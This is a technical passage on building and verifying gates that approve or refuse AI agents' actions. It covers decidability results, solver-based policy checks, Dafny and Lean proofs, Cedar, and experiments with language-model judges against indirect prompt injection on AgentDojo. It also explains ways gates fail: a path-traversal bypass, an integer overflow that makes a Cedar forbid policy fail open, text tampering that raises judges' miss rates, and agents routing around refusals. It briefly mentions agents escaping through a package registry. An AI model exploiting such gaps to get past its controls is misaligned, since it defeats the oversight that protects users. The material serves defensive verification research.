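Policies that count can also simulate a computer. Ray uses a standard result about Minsky machines, which are programs with two counters that start at zero. Each instruction either adds one to a counter or tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts one if it isn't. The result of the test determines which instruction runs next. These machines can carry out any computation, so no procedure can decide for every one of them whether it halts.

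Ray turns such a machine into a policy with two actions, "tick" and "safe". Each "tick" carries out the machine's next instruction, and a "tick" that makes the machine halt violates the policy. "Safe" switches the machine off, after which the policy permits everything.

A gate can easily enforce this policy. It stores the two counters and the current instruction, simulates one step of the machine per tick, and refuses the tick that would make the machine halt. But the gate will refuse an action only if the machine can halt, so no procedure can decide for every policy of this kind whether the policy ever refuses an action.

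### Why the payment cap is easy to analyse

Ray's second theorem identifies a fragment of the policy language in which this question is decidable. Three restrictions do most of the work:

- Counters can only grow.
- Each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number.
- The policy handles each key, such as a recipient, separately. An action that names one key can't read or change another key's counters.

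The question is then in PSPACE, so a program can answer it using memory polynomial in the input size, although the search may take exponential time.

Under the payment cap of 500, for example, a recipient's exact total no longer matters once it exceeds 500. Totals never fall, so any total above 500 fails the current test and every later one. The analysis can therefore treat every total above 500 as 501, and likewise every amount above 500. This leaves 502 possible totals, from 0 to 501, instead of infinitely many.

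| Total before | Amount | Real new total | Total in the analysis | Above 500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 250 | 450 | 450 | no |
| 200 | 350 | 550 | 501 | yes |
| 200 | 10,000 | 10,200 | 501 | yes |

If refunds could reduce the total, this shortcut would fail. A refund of 100 would bring a total of 550 back under the cap but not a total of 10,200, so the analysis would have to distinguish between the two totals.

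Tracking one recipient is also enough. Suppose a sequence pays 200 to Maple, 400 to Oak and 350 to Maple, all on one day. It breaks the cap because Maple's total reaches 550. It would still break the cap without the payment to Oak, because payments to Oak never affect Maple's total. Any violation therefore contains a violation involving only one recipient, so if one recipient's total can never break the cap, no recipient's can.

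The same method detects the badly written rule from the start of this section. The analysis covers 502 totals and two values for the number of earlier payments, "0" and "1 or more", which makes 1,004 combinations. After the first payment, the number stays at "1 or more". The analysis therefore never reaches a total above 500 with no earlier payments, which shows that the rule never refuses anything.

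If one payment adds its amount to two counters with different limits, the analysis has to use the same amount for both. Otherwise it might count the payment as 100 in one counter and 600 in the other, and report a violation that cannot happen.

Minsky machines have been known to be undecidable for decades, but the proof for the fragment comes from Ray's recent preprint. Ray also ran a program that compared the simplified analysis with the full one for caps of up to three and sequences of up to five actions. This is a useful check for mistakes, but it is not a machine-checked proof.

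### What the fragment leaves out

The fragment covers many of the rules that people write for agents. The limits in the table are illustrative.

| Rule | In the fragment? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user who logged in may open files | yes | It compares a name with a stored name |
| Send at most 20 emails an hour to each recipient | yes | A trusted clock labels each email with its hour |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | yes | It needs only a yes-or-no record |
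| Pay at most 2,000 in total, over all recipients | yes | One overall counter only grows |
| Payments minus refunds may not exceed 500 | no | The counter can fall |
| Never pay Oak more than Maple | no | It compares two counters |
| Raise each recipient's cap if a manager has logged in | no | The cap depends on a separate login rule |

A policy that can compare two counters that only grow can simulate a single counter that also falls. One counter records additions and the other records subtractions. Their difference is the simulated counter's value, which is zero exactly when the two are equal. Four growing counters, compared in pairs, can therefore simulate a Minsky machine.

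As with programs, people may still be able to analyse a particular policy that lies outside the fragment.

### Comparing policies with a solver

Many tools analyse policies with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The formula can involve numbers, text and other kinds of data. If the solver finds such values, it returns "satisfiable" and can supply them as an example. If it proves that none exist, it returns "unsatisfiable".

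*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) uses two such searches to check whether two access policies agree. One looks for a request that the first policy permits and the second refuses, and the other looks for the reverse. The policies agree on every request exactly when both searches return unsatisfiable. For example, if someone changes "at most 500" to "less than 500", the first search finds a payment of exactly 500.

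*VEPA* (2026), a system that updates an agent's rules over time, checks for conflicts in a similar way. It rejects an update if the same event could match both a rule that allows it and a rule that refuses it.

Some mistakes can be found without a solver. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates for tool calls, compares the data each rule reads with the data the tool accepts. In an airline policy and a retail policy, it found nine cases in which a rule read data the tool never receives and so would have blocked the tool permanently. The check takes milliseconds, but it can't find mistakes like the one in the badly written payment rule, because that rule reads the right data.

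Questions about whole runs are harder because a run can have any length. *MANTRA* (2026), which builds tests for tool-using agents, makes the search finite by considering only a fixed number of steps, so it misses any conflict that needs more steps.

The arithmetic in the rules determines whether a solver can always answer. Linear integer arithmetic allows whole numbers, addition, comparison and multiplication by a fixed number, as in 20*x* + 30*y* > 500. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger published a procedure that decides it. If formulas can also contain products of unknowns, no procedure can decide all of them. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 by showing that no procedure can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution.

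Designers who want analysable policies restrict the policy language, as the designers of the access-control language Cedar did. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) points out that conflicts between rules that test exact values and ranges are decidable with linear integer arithmetic. If a rule depends on a classifier's score, however, a conflict can also depend on which inputs the classifier receives, which the policy doesn't specify.

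### When the solver gives no answer

Solvers can also check actions at run time. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) applies them to agents that call tools. A gate needs a solver mainly when an action leaves some values unspecified, since otherwise the gate can compute the result directly.

Suppose the payment assistant proposes a formula that calculates a payment from three positive whole numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, which someone will enter later. The payment must not exceed 500 for any permitted inputs. The gate uses the solver to search for permitted inputs that break this rule. It accepts the formula only if the solver proves that there are none, and rejects it if the solver finds some, returns "unknown" or takes longer than 30 seconds.

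| Formula for the payment | Solver's answer | Verdict | Does the formula comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20*x* + 30*y*, with *x* and *y* at most 10 | unsatisfiable | accept | yes, the most it pays is 500 |
| 20*x* + 30*y*, with *x* and *y* at most 11 | satisfiable: *x* = 11, *y* = 11 | refuse | no, it can pay 550 |
| 600 if *x*³ + *y*³ = *z*³, otherwise 50 | may be "unknown" or a timeout | refuse | yes, it always pays 50 |

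The third formula complies because no two positive cubes add up to another cube, which is a case of Fermat's Last Theorem. If the solver can't prove this, it gives no answer, and the gate refuses a harmless formula. Like a refusal at a deadline, this refusal keeps the gate accept-sound and total but makes it incomplete. The gate's acceptances still depend on the solver being correct.

Programmers can easily get this mapping wrong. A gate that refuses only when the solver returns "satisfiable" will accept whenever the solver times out. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a gate for tool calls, avoids a similar mistake by allowing a call only if policy evaluation finished without errors. Without this condition, a gate could treat a prohibition that failed to run as one that did not apply.

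How often a solver fails to answer depends heavily on the problems. In *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), where language models translate logic puzzles into programs for a solver, the widely used solver Z3 exceeded its 30-second limit in only 3 of 9,200 runs. *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) used much harder problems, about lists of any length. With a 20-minute limit, Z3 solved 141 of them and another solver, cvc5, solved 321. The average times imply a total of about 1,015 problems, so Z3 solved about 14% and cvc5 about 32%.

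Giving a gate more time would rarely have helped it solve problems like these. Z3 solved 141 of them in an average of 0.79 seconds each, so at most three could have taken longer than 30 seconds. Guidance from a language model raised the number that Z3 solved to 701, but those took an average of 77 seconds each.

As with scripts, the gate can avoid the hard question by checking each payment as it arrives. If someone enters 3, 4 and 5 into the formula with cubes, 27 + 64 is 91, not 125, so the payment is 50 and is within the cap.

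## Machine-checked proofs about working gates

Most of the guarantees so far rest on proofs written for human readers, who miss mistakes. For example, Ray's proof about irreversible tool calls relied on a bad prefix in a sequence that had none. Software such as proof assistants and program verifiers would have rejected that step.

In a proof assistant, such as Lean, people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small component, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program verifier, such as Dafny, automates more of the proving. The programmer writes code and the conditions it must meet, and the verifier turns these into formulas for an SMT solver. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, points out that the solver may fail on complex properties and that, with either tool, someone still has to find the loop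 invariants.

Neither tool can check that a theorem is the right one to prove, or that its definitions describe the real system.

### Termination in Lean and Dafny

Before anyone can reason from a function's definition, both tools require an argument that the function always stops. Otherwise, someone could define *f*(*n*) = *f*(*n*) + 1, subtract *f*(*n*) from both sides and obtain 0 = 1, from which every statement follows.

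The usual way to prove that a function stops is to find a quantity that shrinks with each call and can't shrink forever. For example, a function that totals a day's payments can take the first payment and call itself on the rest. The list gets shorter each time, so the function eventually stops.

Totality here means that the computation ends, with no bound on how long it takes. For example, Lean accepts the Ackermann function, which has a three-line definition and a short termination argument. Its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, and a program that followed the definition step by step would never finish computing it in practice.

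### Containment verification

The workshop paper *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses Dafny to verify the software between a language model and its tools. This software acts as a gate, either carrying out or refusing each action the model chooses.

The proof assumes nothing about the model. In Dafny, the model is a method with no body that returns a value of type "action". This type lists the kinds of action the software accepts and the data each contains. Because the method has no body, Dafny must prove the safety conditions for every value it could return. This technique is called a havoc oracle.

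The proof compares two state machines. The abstract specification, *M*, is simple enough to prove safe directly. The operational model, *I*, describes the software's behavior in more detail. In each machine, an action *a* in state *s* produces an event *e* and a new state *s*′. If the machine refuses the action, the event has no effect on the outside world. Each machine's policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on these steps.

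For the payment assistant, *M* could store only the day's total for a recipient, while *I* stores the list of payments. Their states match when the listed payments add up to the total.

| Action | List in *I* afterwards | Total in *M* afterwards | Event in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 200 | 200 | 200 | sent 200 |
| Pay 250 | 200, 250 | 450 | sent 250 |
| Pay 100 | 200, 250 | 450 | no effect |
| Pay 50 | 200, 250, 50 | 500 | sent 50 |

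*I* refines *M* if three conditions hold:

- The initial states match.
- Whenever two states match and *I* can take a step, *M* can take a step with the same action that produces a matching event and ends in a matching state.
- If a step of *M* satisfies its policy Π_M, the matching step of *I* satisfies its policy Π_I.

The soundness theorem states that if *I* refines *M*, and every step of *M* satisfies Π_M whatever actions arrive, then every step of *I* satisfies Π_I, whatever chooses the actions.

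The proof is by induction. The initial state of any run of *I* matches the initial state of *M*. If the states match after *n* steps, then by the second condition *M* has a step that matches the next step of *I*, after which the states match again. Repeating this builds a run of *M* with the same actions. Every step of that run satisfies Π_M because *M* is safe for all actions, so by the third condition every step of the run of *I* satisfies Π_I.

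The theorem also assumes that both machines are total, meaning that every state and action has at least one possible event and next state. The proof doesn't use this assumption directly, but the theorem would cover less without it because it is about infinite traces. If *I* paid 600 and then got stuck, no infinite trace would include that payment. The lemma that Dafny checked is about finite traces, so it covers such a run without the assumption. In either version, the existence of a next state doesn't show that the software computes it in time.

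The result is accept-soundness only, so software that refused every action could also satisfy the theorem.

To apply the theorem to a deployed agent, Moon and Varshney add an assumption they call effect exclusivity, which requires complete mediation and requires every outside effect to appear in the formal model as an event. They argue that the guarantee then doesn't weaken as AI models become more capable. The theorem does hold however capable the agent is, but a more capable agent may be better at finding a way around the interface, as the agents that escaped through a package registry did.

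### The PocketFlow case

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs an agent as a graph of tasks. An action determines which task runs next. They verified its main loop for an interface with four kinds of action, under three rules:

- the agent reads files only inside its workspace;
- it calls only tools on an approved list;
- it takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

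The proof consists of six Dafny modules. Language models wrote the specification, the model and the proof in a seven-phase process, so Moon and Varshney give no line count or figure for human effort. They ran the process four times, on two agents, and each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Every final proof succeeded, and Dafny checked the proof for each path through the graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

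Dafny then compiled the verified loop to Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled program recorded only permitted events. The proof covers the state machine in Dafny, so the claim that the running Python matches it depends on the compiler and these tests.

For the first rule, the checked lemma requires each file path to start with the workspace's path. If this check only compares text and the workspace is /work, the path /work/../secrets/key passes, although an operating system would open a file outside the workspace. Unless another component resolves the dots first, the agent could read that file and the theorem would still be true.

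The second rule means little if the approved tools include a general shell, for the reason Franco and Gershenson gave about interpreters.

### Empty specifications

A specification can be true just because there is nothing it applies to. For example, "Every payment on this list is at most 500" is true of an empty list. If a faulty model never adds payments to the list, a verifier will confirm the rule no matter how much the assistant pays.

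This is a particular risk when a language model writes the specification, because it can make the proof succeed by describing whatever the code already does. Moon and Varshney therefore had their system write the safety property without access to the code. Each specification and proof then had to pass three tests:

1. Dafny can read the files and check their types within 30 seconds.
2. Verification fails when the system empties the proof and removes almost all of its invariant. If it still succeeded, the specification would demand too little.
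3. Verification fails when a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file.

The tests missed an empty rule in the second agent, which looks up documents before answering. This agent may read only documents on an approved list, but the template for the safety property had a field for tool calls and none for documents.

Moon and Varshney compared two versions of the process. The version without access to the code treated each document as a tool call, so the rule "every tool call is on the approved list" checked the documents. The version with access correctly excluded documents from the list of tool calls, which left the list empty. The rule was then always true, and nothing checked the documents.

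Both versions passed all three tests. The tests altered the parts of the proof that concern the loop's structure and never checked whether each safety rule applied to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also testing that each list in the policy can be non-empty in at least one reachable state. The comparison covers only two agents, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

### Cedar's design

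Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, an open-source language for authorization policies. An application sends Cedar a request that specifies who wants to do what to which resource, along with any relevant data. Each policy either permits or forbids requests that meet its conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy is satisfied and no forbid policy is.

The language has no loops or recursive functions. A policy is a finite expression, and the evaluator works through its parts, each smaller than the whole, so evaluation always ends. Checking membership in nested groups needs no open-ended search, because the data already lists every group that a user or resource belongs to, directly or indirectly.

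Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a model of the language in Lean and seven properties they proved about it:

- If any forbid policy is satisfied, Cedar denies the request.
- If no permit policy is satisfied, Cedar denies the request.
- If Cedar allows a request, some permit policy was satisfied.
- The order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference.
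- Cedar can skip policies that its index marks as irrelevant without changing the decision.
- If the validator, which checks policies before use, accepts a policy, evaluating it never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a user.
- Every function in the model terminates.

The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs have 5,714, of which 4,686 are about the validator. Lean checks all the proofs and compiles the model in about three minutes. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, the model and proofs took six months.

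Writing the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator. One made it run forever on a certain input, and Disselkoen and colleagues found it while trying to prove that the validator always terminates.

### A Cedar policy that fails open

These theorems describe how Cedar combines policies, but a policy can still have an unintended effect. Suppose one policy permits payments to approved suppliers, and another forbids a payment if the day's total plus the amount exceeds 500. The application supplies the total, which is 450.

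| Request | Permit policy | Forbid policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Maple (approved) 50 | satisfied | not satisfied | allow |
| Pay Maple 100 | satisfied | satisfied | deny |
| Pay Birch (not approved) 20 | not satisfied | not satisfied | deny |
| Pay Maple 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 | satisfied | error | allow |

The last amount is the largest whole number Cedar can represent, so adding 450 causes an overflow error. Cedar ignores any policy that ends in an error, so it ignores the forbid policy and allows the payment. The validator rules out type errors but not overflow. Allowing the payment is consistent with all seven theorems because the forbid policy was not satisfied.

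The bank would presumably refuse such a payment, but the same mistake could matter where no other check follows. A safer version puts the cap in the permit policy. If an overflow then occurs, no permit policy is satisfied, so Cedar denies the request.

### Translating Cedar policies for a solver

*Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the Cedar policy language, describes a sound and complete translation from policies to logical formulas. Cedar's documentation defines the Lean version of the translation as sound if the formula represents every decision Cedar can make on a valid input, and complete if every decision the formula represents is one that Cedar makes on some valid input.

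*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) builds verified analyses on this translation. One checks whether a set of policies denies every valid request. It produces a formula that has a solution exactly when Cedar would allow some valid request under those policies. If the solver proves the formula has no solution, soundness guarantees that the policies deny every valid request. If the solver finds a solution, completeness guarantees that the analysis can turn it into a real request that Cedar allows.

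Cedar's documentation also describes an analysis that checks whether two sets of policies are equivalent. It would find the overflow if applied to the two versions of the payment cap, because the translation represents errors as well as ordinary results.

The hardest part of the completeness proof was turning a solver's answer into valid Cedar data. The answer defines a value for infinitely many users, resources and groups, but an application stores only finitely many. The answer may also contain impossible data, such as the course category that was its own ancestor in Torlak's example of an online school. A verified component keeps only the items that matter to the policies and repairs their groups.

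The designers could have ruled out such loops with a formula about all possible groups, but such formulas often make solvers time out or return "unknown". The formula in the example instead restricts only the groups that affect the answer.

With these components in place, Torlak modelled and verified five analyses used at AWS in one working day. Three later extensions to the language took four to eight days each. On example applications, a demonstration tool generated each query in under 20 milliseconds and solved it in under 40. It found possible policy mistakes in three of eight applications.

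The proofs don't cover the solver, cvc5. Cedar's Lean code runs it as a separate program, so an error in cvc5 can make an analysis wrong.

### Testing the production code against the model

Applications run a version of Cedar written in Rust, not the Lean model. Disselkoen and colleagues considered deploying code generated from Lean but expected it to be hard to debug and maintain. They also judged that Rust verification tools were not ready for code of this size, about 15,700 lines.

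They instead compare the two versions by differential random testing. A program generates policies, data and requests, runs both versions on them and reports any disagreement. Each test program runs for six hours a day, and most try millions of inputs in that time. Where there is no Lean model, as for the policy parser, random tests check general properties of the Rust code. The tests found 21 bugs.

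| Test | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The Rust authorizer agrees with the model | 6 |
| The Rust validator agrees with the model | 4 |
| Printing a policy and parsing it again gives the same policy | 6 |
| Formatting a policy does not change it | 2 |
| Policies that pass validation cause no type errors | 3 |

Some disagreements came from mistakes in the model, which rejected one valid form of network address. Another arose because the designers had not decided how to measure the length of a text. There were several reasonable ways to do it, and the two versions used different ones. The team eventually removed the feature.

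Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed, all of which the team has fixed. Random inputs almost never triggered the validator's endless computation, which only the termination proof exposed. The Rust evaluator also handled group membership incorrectly, but the generator never produced an input that revealed it. Such a mistake could lead the evaluator to allow a request that the Lean model denies, even though every theorem about the model would still be true.

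Running more tests does not help much if the inputs are too simple. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false". A new generator also produces text, numbers and other expressions, and 9.7% of its true-or-false expressions were just "true" or "false".

### What Alglave and Cousot checked

Alglave and Cousot used three tools, each for a different part of their work. They encoded theorems from the preprint in Lean and checked the proofs, which rely only on Lean's core library and three standard axioms. The Lean proofs include results about when a system can merge similar claims without changing its conclusions, but two results about how much computation this takes have only paper proofs.

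Alglave and Cousot used the solver Z3 on the passport example. For each of 110 statements, such as a verdict or a reason for rejection, the solver showed that the statement's negation contradicts the facts of the example. If those facts contradicted each other, this method would "prove" anything, but the 67,674 formulas describing them are consistent. Alglave and Cousot also deleted the one fact that makes Oma's old form check stale. Exactly the three statements that depend on it failed, so the check was sensitive to that fact. However, they translated the example into formulas by hand, and no tool has compared the result with the preprint.

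The third part is a working gate, a library in the programming language OCaml. It applies the five checks of the certificate, the policy, and a separate check on the pattern of events in the trace. Just before an action takes effect, the library rechecks the current state and uses up a single-use permission. In one trial, it let the app export a passport form as a PDF, blocked the export of a form that the user had edited after confirming it, and rejected an attempt to reuse the first permission.

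A small experiment ran different combinations of checks on three valid and five invalid cases.

| Checks applied | Valid cases accepted | Invalid cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the data format | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Event pattern only | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Permission, policy and agreement with the record | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| All | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |

With any one of the five certificate checks removed, the other four still rejected every invalid case, so the experiment doesn't show that all five are necessary.

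The median time for a verdict rose from 4 microseconds with 8 events to 93 microseconds with 304. Preparing the test data took much longer, about an eighth of a second for the largest case. These times exclude the event-pattern checker, the network and the action itself.

Alglave and Cousot wrote or generated all the test cases and used no live model. The results show that the library follows their definitions on these cases, but the tests do not measure its error rate in real use. The Lean proofs are about the definitions and do not establish that the OCaml code implements them correctly.

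### What each guarantee still depends on

Each project leaves a different trusted base.

| Project | Trusted base |
|---|---|
| Containment verification | The policy and the way the proof matches the two machines; Dafny and its compiler; the code that turns a model's text into typed actions; effect exclusivity |
| Cedar's decisions | The policies and the data supplied with each request; Lean's kernel; the Lean model; the parser; agreement between Rust and the model, which only tests support |
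| Cedar's analyses | The question someone chose to ask; the description of valid data; Lean's kernel; the solver and the code that calls it |
| Alglave and Cousot's library | The domain knowledge, sources and policy; the OCaml code and compiler; the event-pattern checker; the services that report the state of the world and carry out actions |

All four also depend on the operating system and the hardware. The next table lists failures that would make the system unsafe even though the theorems would still be true.

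| Project | Wrong policy | Effect outside the modelled interface | Translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment verification | The approved tools include a shell | A tool opens a network connection directly from Python | The compiled Python omits a check |
| Cedar's decisions | A forbid policy overflows | The application carries out an operation without asking Cedar | The Rust code gets group membership wrong |
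| Cedar's analyses | Someone checks that two policies agree when both are wrong | The application uses data that the description does not allow | The code that calls the solver alters the formula |
| Alglave and Cousot's library | The domain knowledge contains an outdated renewal rule | The app submits a form without calling the library | The OCaml code judges stale evidence differently from the definition |

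Some projects accept a less expressive policy language to reduce the third kind of failure. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) replaces the policy interpreter with C code that a machine generates and checks for each policy. Cedar relies on tests to connect its model to the running code. This approach uses a proof instead, but its policy language is narrower than Cedar's. According to the paper, both approaches still require trust, but in different places.

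## Experiments with imperfect judges and live agents

Machine-checked proofs suit rules that a program can test exactly, such as a cap or a list of approved tools. Other rules depend on what a text means. If an email assistant must not send personal data to anyone outside the company, the gate can compare the recipient with a list, but it needs a judge to decide whether the email contains personal data. The judge, usually a language model or a trained classifier, makes mistakes.

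### Misses and false blocks

A judge typically scores each proposal, and the gate refuses any whose score reaches a threshold. Two error rates then replace soundness and completeness. The miss rate is the share of violating proposals that the gate accepts, and the false-block rate is the share of compliant proposals that it refuses. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false blocks, as in this illustrative table for the email assistant.

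| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above every score | 100% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 40% |
| Below every score | 0% | 100% |

A gate can also achieve error rates between those in the rows by choosing its threshold at random. If it uses 0.5 or 0.2 with equal probability for each email, it misses 3% of violations and blocks 25% of compliant emails. The best attainable pairs of error rates form a curve called an ROC curve.

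Ray identifies this curve with a result that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. Each score has a ratio, which is its frequency among violations divided by its frequency among compliant actions. The best gate refuses the scores with the highest ratios first and continues until the miss rate is low enough, randomizing at the borderline score if necessary. When higher scores always have higher ratios, this rule is a threshold on the score.

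No other rule that uses the same information can do better. Extra information, such as the messages that led to the email, can improve the best attainable pairs and never worsens them. A particular judge may still do worse with more text, because it may not use the text well.

### How misses add up over a run

A low miss rate can still be too high for a long run. If a gate misses each violation with probability *β*, independently of the others, and all *H* proposals in a run are violations, the probability that at least one gets through is

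1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*.

If a judge misses 1% of violations and all 50 proposals are violations, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 39%. An attacker who can keep trying may come close to this case. If each proposal has only a one in ten chance of being a violation, the chance of accepting at least one violation is about 5%.

Errors are often not independent, because a judge that misses one disguised request may miss similar ones. However the errors are related, the probability of at least one miss in *H* proposals is at most *H* times the miss rate. To keep the risk for 50 proposals to at most 5% by this bound, the gate needs a miss rate of at most 0.1%.

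### A certificate based on past violations

Ray sets the threshold by conformal calibration, which derives limits on errors from the ranks of past scores. The designer chooses a target *δ* for the probability that a run contains a miss, and then follows three steps:

1. Collect *n* actions that people have labelled as violations, and have the judge score them.
2. Compute *k*, which is (*n* + 1)*δ*/*H* rounded down to a whole number.
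3. Use the *k*-th lowest of the scores as the threshold. If *k* is 0, refuse everything.

The main assumption is that violations in use are exchangeable with those in the sample, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. The gate misses a new violation only if its score is below the *k*-th lowest score in the sample. Since the new score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks, this happens with probability at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most *δ*/*H*. The total risk over *H* proposals is therefore at most *δ*.

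With 19 violating examples, one proposal and a target of 5%, *k* is 20 × 0.05 = 1. The threshold is then the lowest score in the sample, so the gate catches all 19 examples. A new violation has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below the threshold. With 18 examples that chance would be 1 in 19, or 5.3%, which exceeds the target even though the gate would catch all 18.

| Target for the run | Proposals in the run | Limit per proposal | Violating examples needed |
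|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.1% | 999 |

If there are fewer examples than the last column requires, *k* is 0 and the gate refuses everything. This meets the target because the certificate does not limit false blocks.

The bound is also an average over the possible calibration samples, so a designer with an unlucky sample may get a gate whose miss rate exceeds the target without knowing it. The assumption behind the bound fails if new kinds of violation appear or if someone tampers with the judge's input. Ray found that altering the text a judge sees raised the miss rates of most judges tested this way.

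Designers can avoid dividing the target by *H* if they calibrate on complete runs. For a 5% target, 19 runs would be enough if the gate missed nothing in any of them. But this method requires the recorded runs to be exchangeable with runs in which the gate is active, and they may not be if refusals change what the agent does next.

### Twenty-three judges on the same instructions

Ray tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. Its attacks are indirect prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in data that it will read, such as an email. The test used 97 user instructions as compliant items and 35 attacker goals as violations. The 23 judges, which included small open models and commercial ones such as Claude Opus 4.5, each scored all 132 items.

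A common measure of a judge is the probability that it scores a random violation higher than a random compliant item, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5. The 23 judges ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models were not consistently better. Gemma-2-9B, Google's open model with 9 billion parameters, reached 0.81, and no other judge was detectably better after correction for the number of comparisons. But the test used so few items that it could easily have missed differences of less than about 0.1.

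To test calibration, Ray split the items in half 500 times, set a threshold on each half and measured the errors on the other. Each half contained *n* = 17 or 18 of the 35 violations, so for a 5% target, (*n* + 1)*δ* is 0.90 or 0.95, which rounds down to 0. At 0, the procedure requires a gate to refuse everything, whatever the quality of the judge, and all 23 gates did.

At a 10% target, *k* is 1, so the threshold is the lowest score among the violations in the calibration half. A single attack that looks harmless can therefore lower the threshold for every item. With Gemma-2-9B, the gate missed 1.0% of violations and falsely blocked 78% of compliant items (95% interval, 66% to 90%). At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper limit for that estimate was 26.4%, so the data do not confirm that the gate met the target.

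The cost was much lower on a set of 60 tool calls covering money transfers, personal data and destructive commands. The table gives the results at the 10% target for four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

| Judge's parameters | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0% | 100% |
| 3 billion | 6.9% | 58% |
| 7 billion | 6.4% | 3% |
| 32 billion | 3.8% | 4% |

Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta trained to detect harmful content, also performed differently on the two test sets. It missed 15% of the violations among the 60 tool calls and 46% of those from AgentDojo, with false-block rates of 9% and 10%. A judge's error rates therefore describe its performance on the population of actions tested, and designers have to measure them again on their own system's actions.

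The AgentDojo items are hard partly because the judges saw only the instructions. "Send 50 to this account" is a normal request from the user but an attack in a stranger's email. A judge that sees only those words has to give both cases the same score, just as the gate with an old copy of the supplier list had to give Maple Plumbing the same verdict in both worlds.

Another of Ray's experiments isolated this effect with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge almost always gave the unauthorised call a higher score, for a result of 0.97 on the same scale. The 3-billion-parameter judge's result was only 0.56 because it gave both calls the same score in 108 pairs. The experiment tests whether a judge uses the source of an instruction, but it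 does not measure how often the judge would be right in real use.

### A gate on a live agent

Scores on fixed items do not show what happens when a gate intervenes in an agent's work, so Ray ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate, and again with each of two gates. The gates used fixed thresholds instead of the conformal procedure, so the results do not test the certificate.

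| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, far more than chance would explain, by blocking 78% of all the calls the agent proposed. That percentage includes any calls that were violations, so unlike Gemma's figure, it is not a false-block rate. The lighter gate had no statistically significant effect overall.

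The stricter gate's drawbacks were clearest in the 560 office episodes. It blocked 85% of the calls and reduced task success from 26.4% to 16.3%, although no attack succeeded in these episodes even without a gate. All 45 attacks that succeeded without a gate were in the other 389 episodes, so the attack success rate there was 11.6% without a gate, compared with 1.0% with the stricter one.

The agent was a small model that completed only a quarter of its tasks. A stronger agent might lose more useful work to the same gate or find more ways around its refusals.

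### When blocking changes what the agent does next

A gate can expose an agent to new attacks even though it never proposes actions itself, because the agent reacts to refusals. Suppose a gate wrongly refuses to let the assistant open the latest bank statement. The assistant may search old emails for the same information, and one of those emails may contain an attacker's instruction that it would otherwise never have read.

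To look for such cases, Ray repeated the 389 episodes and compared each episode with and without a gate.

| Outcome | 3-billion judge | 7-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded only without the gate | 34 | 29 |
| Attack succeeded only with the gate | 5 | 22 |

Ray attributes the attacks in the last row to changes in the agent's path after a refusal, but the agent's behavior also varied between runs. Without a gate, the same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the original experiment and 38 in the repeat. The five cases with the stricter gate could therefore be partly due to chance, although the general point does not depend on them.

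Records of an agent running without a gate cannot show how it would respond to one. Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically until a gate refuses something. The probabilities below are illustrative. Each assistant makes up to two proposals, and the judge gives every proposal the same score.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal is a violation | 50% | 50% |
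| Second is a violation, if the gate accepted the first | 0% | 0% |
| Second is a violation, if the gate refused the first | 0% | 50% |
| Fewest false blocks per run with no misses | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A gate that must never miss has to refuse the first proposal, because the score gives no information about it. Half of those refusals are false blocks. With A, the gate can then accept the second proposal. With B, it must refuse again, and half of those refusals are also false blocks. The average number of false blocks per run is therefore 0.5 with A and 1.0 with B. No analysis of ungated records or the judge's scores can reveal this difference, because both are the same for A and B. Developers have to run the agent with the gate in place, or have a reliable model of how it reacts to refusals.

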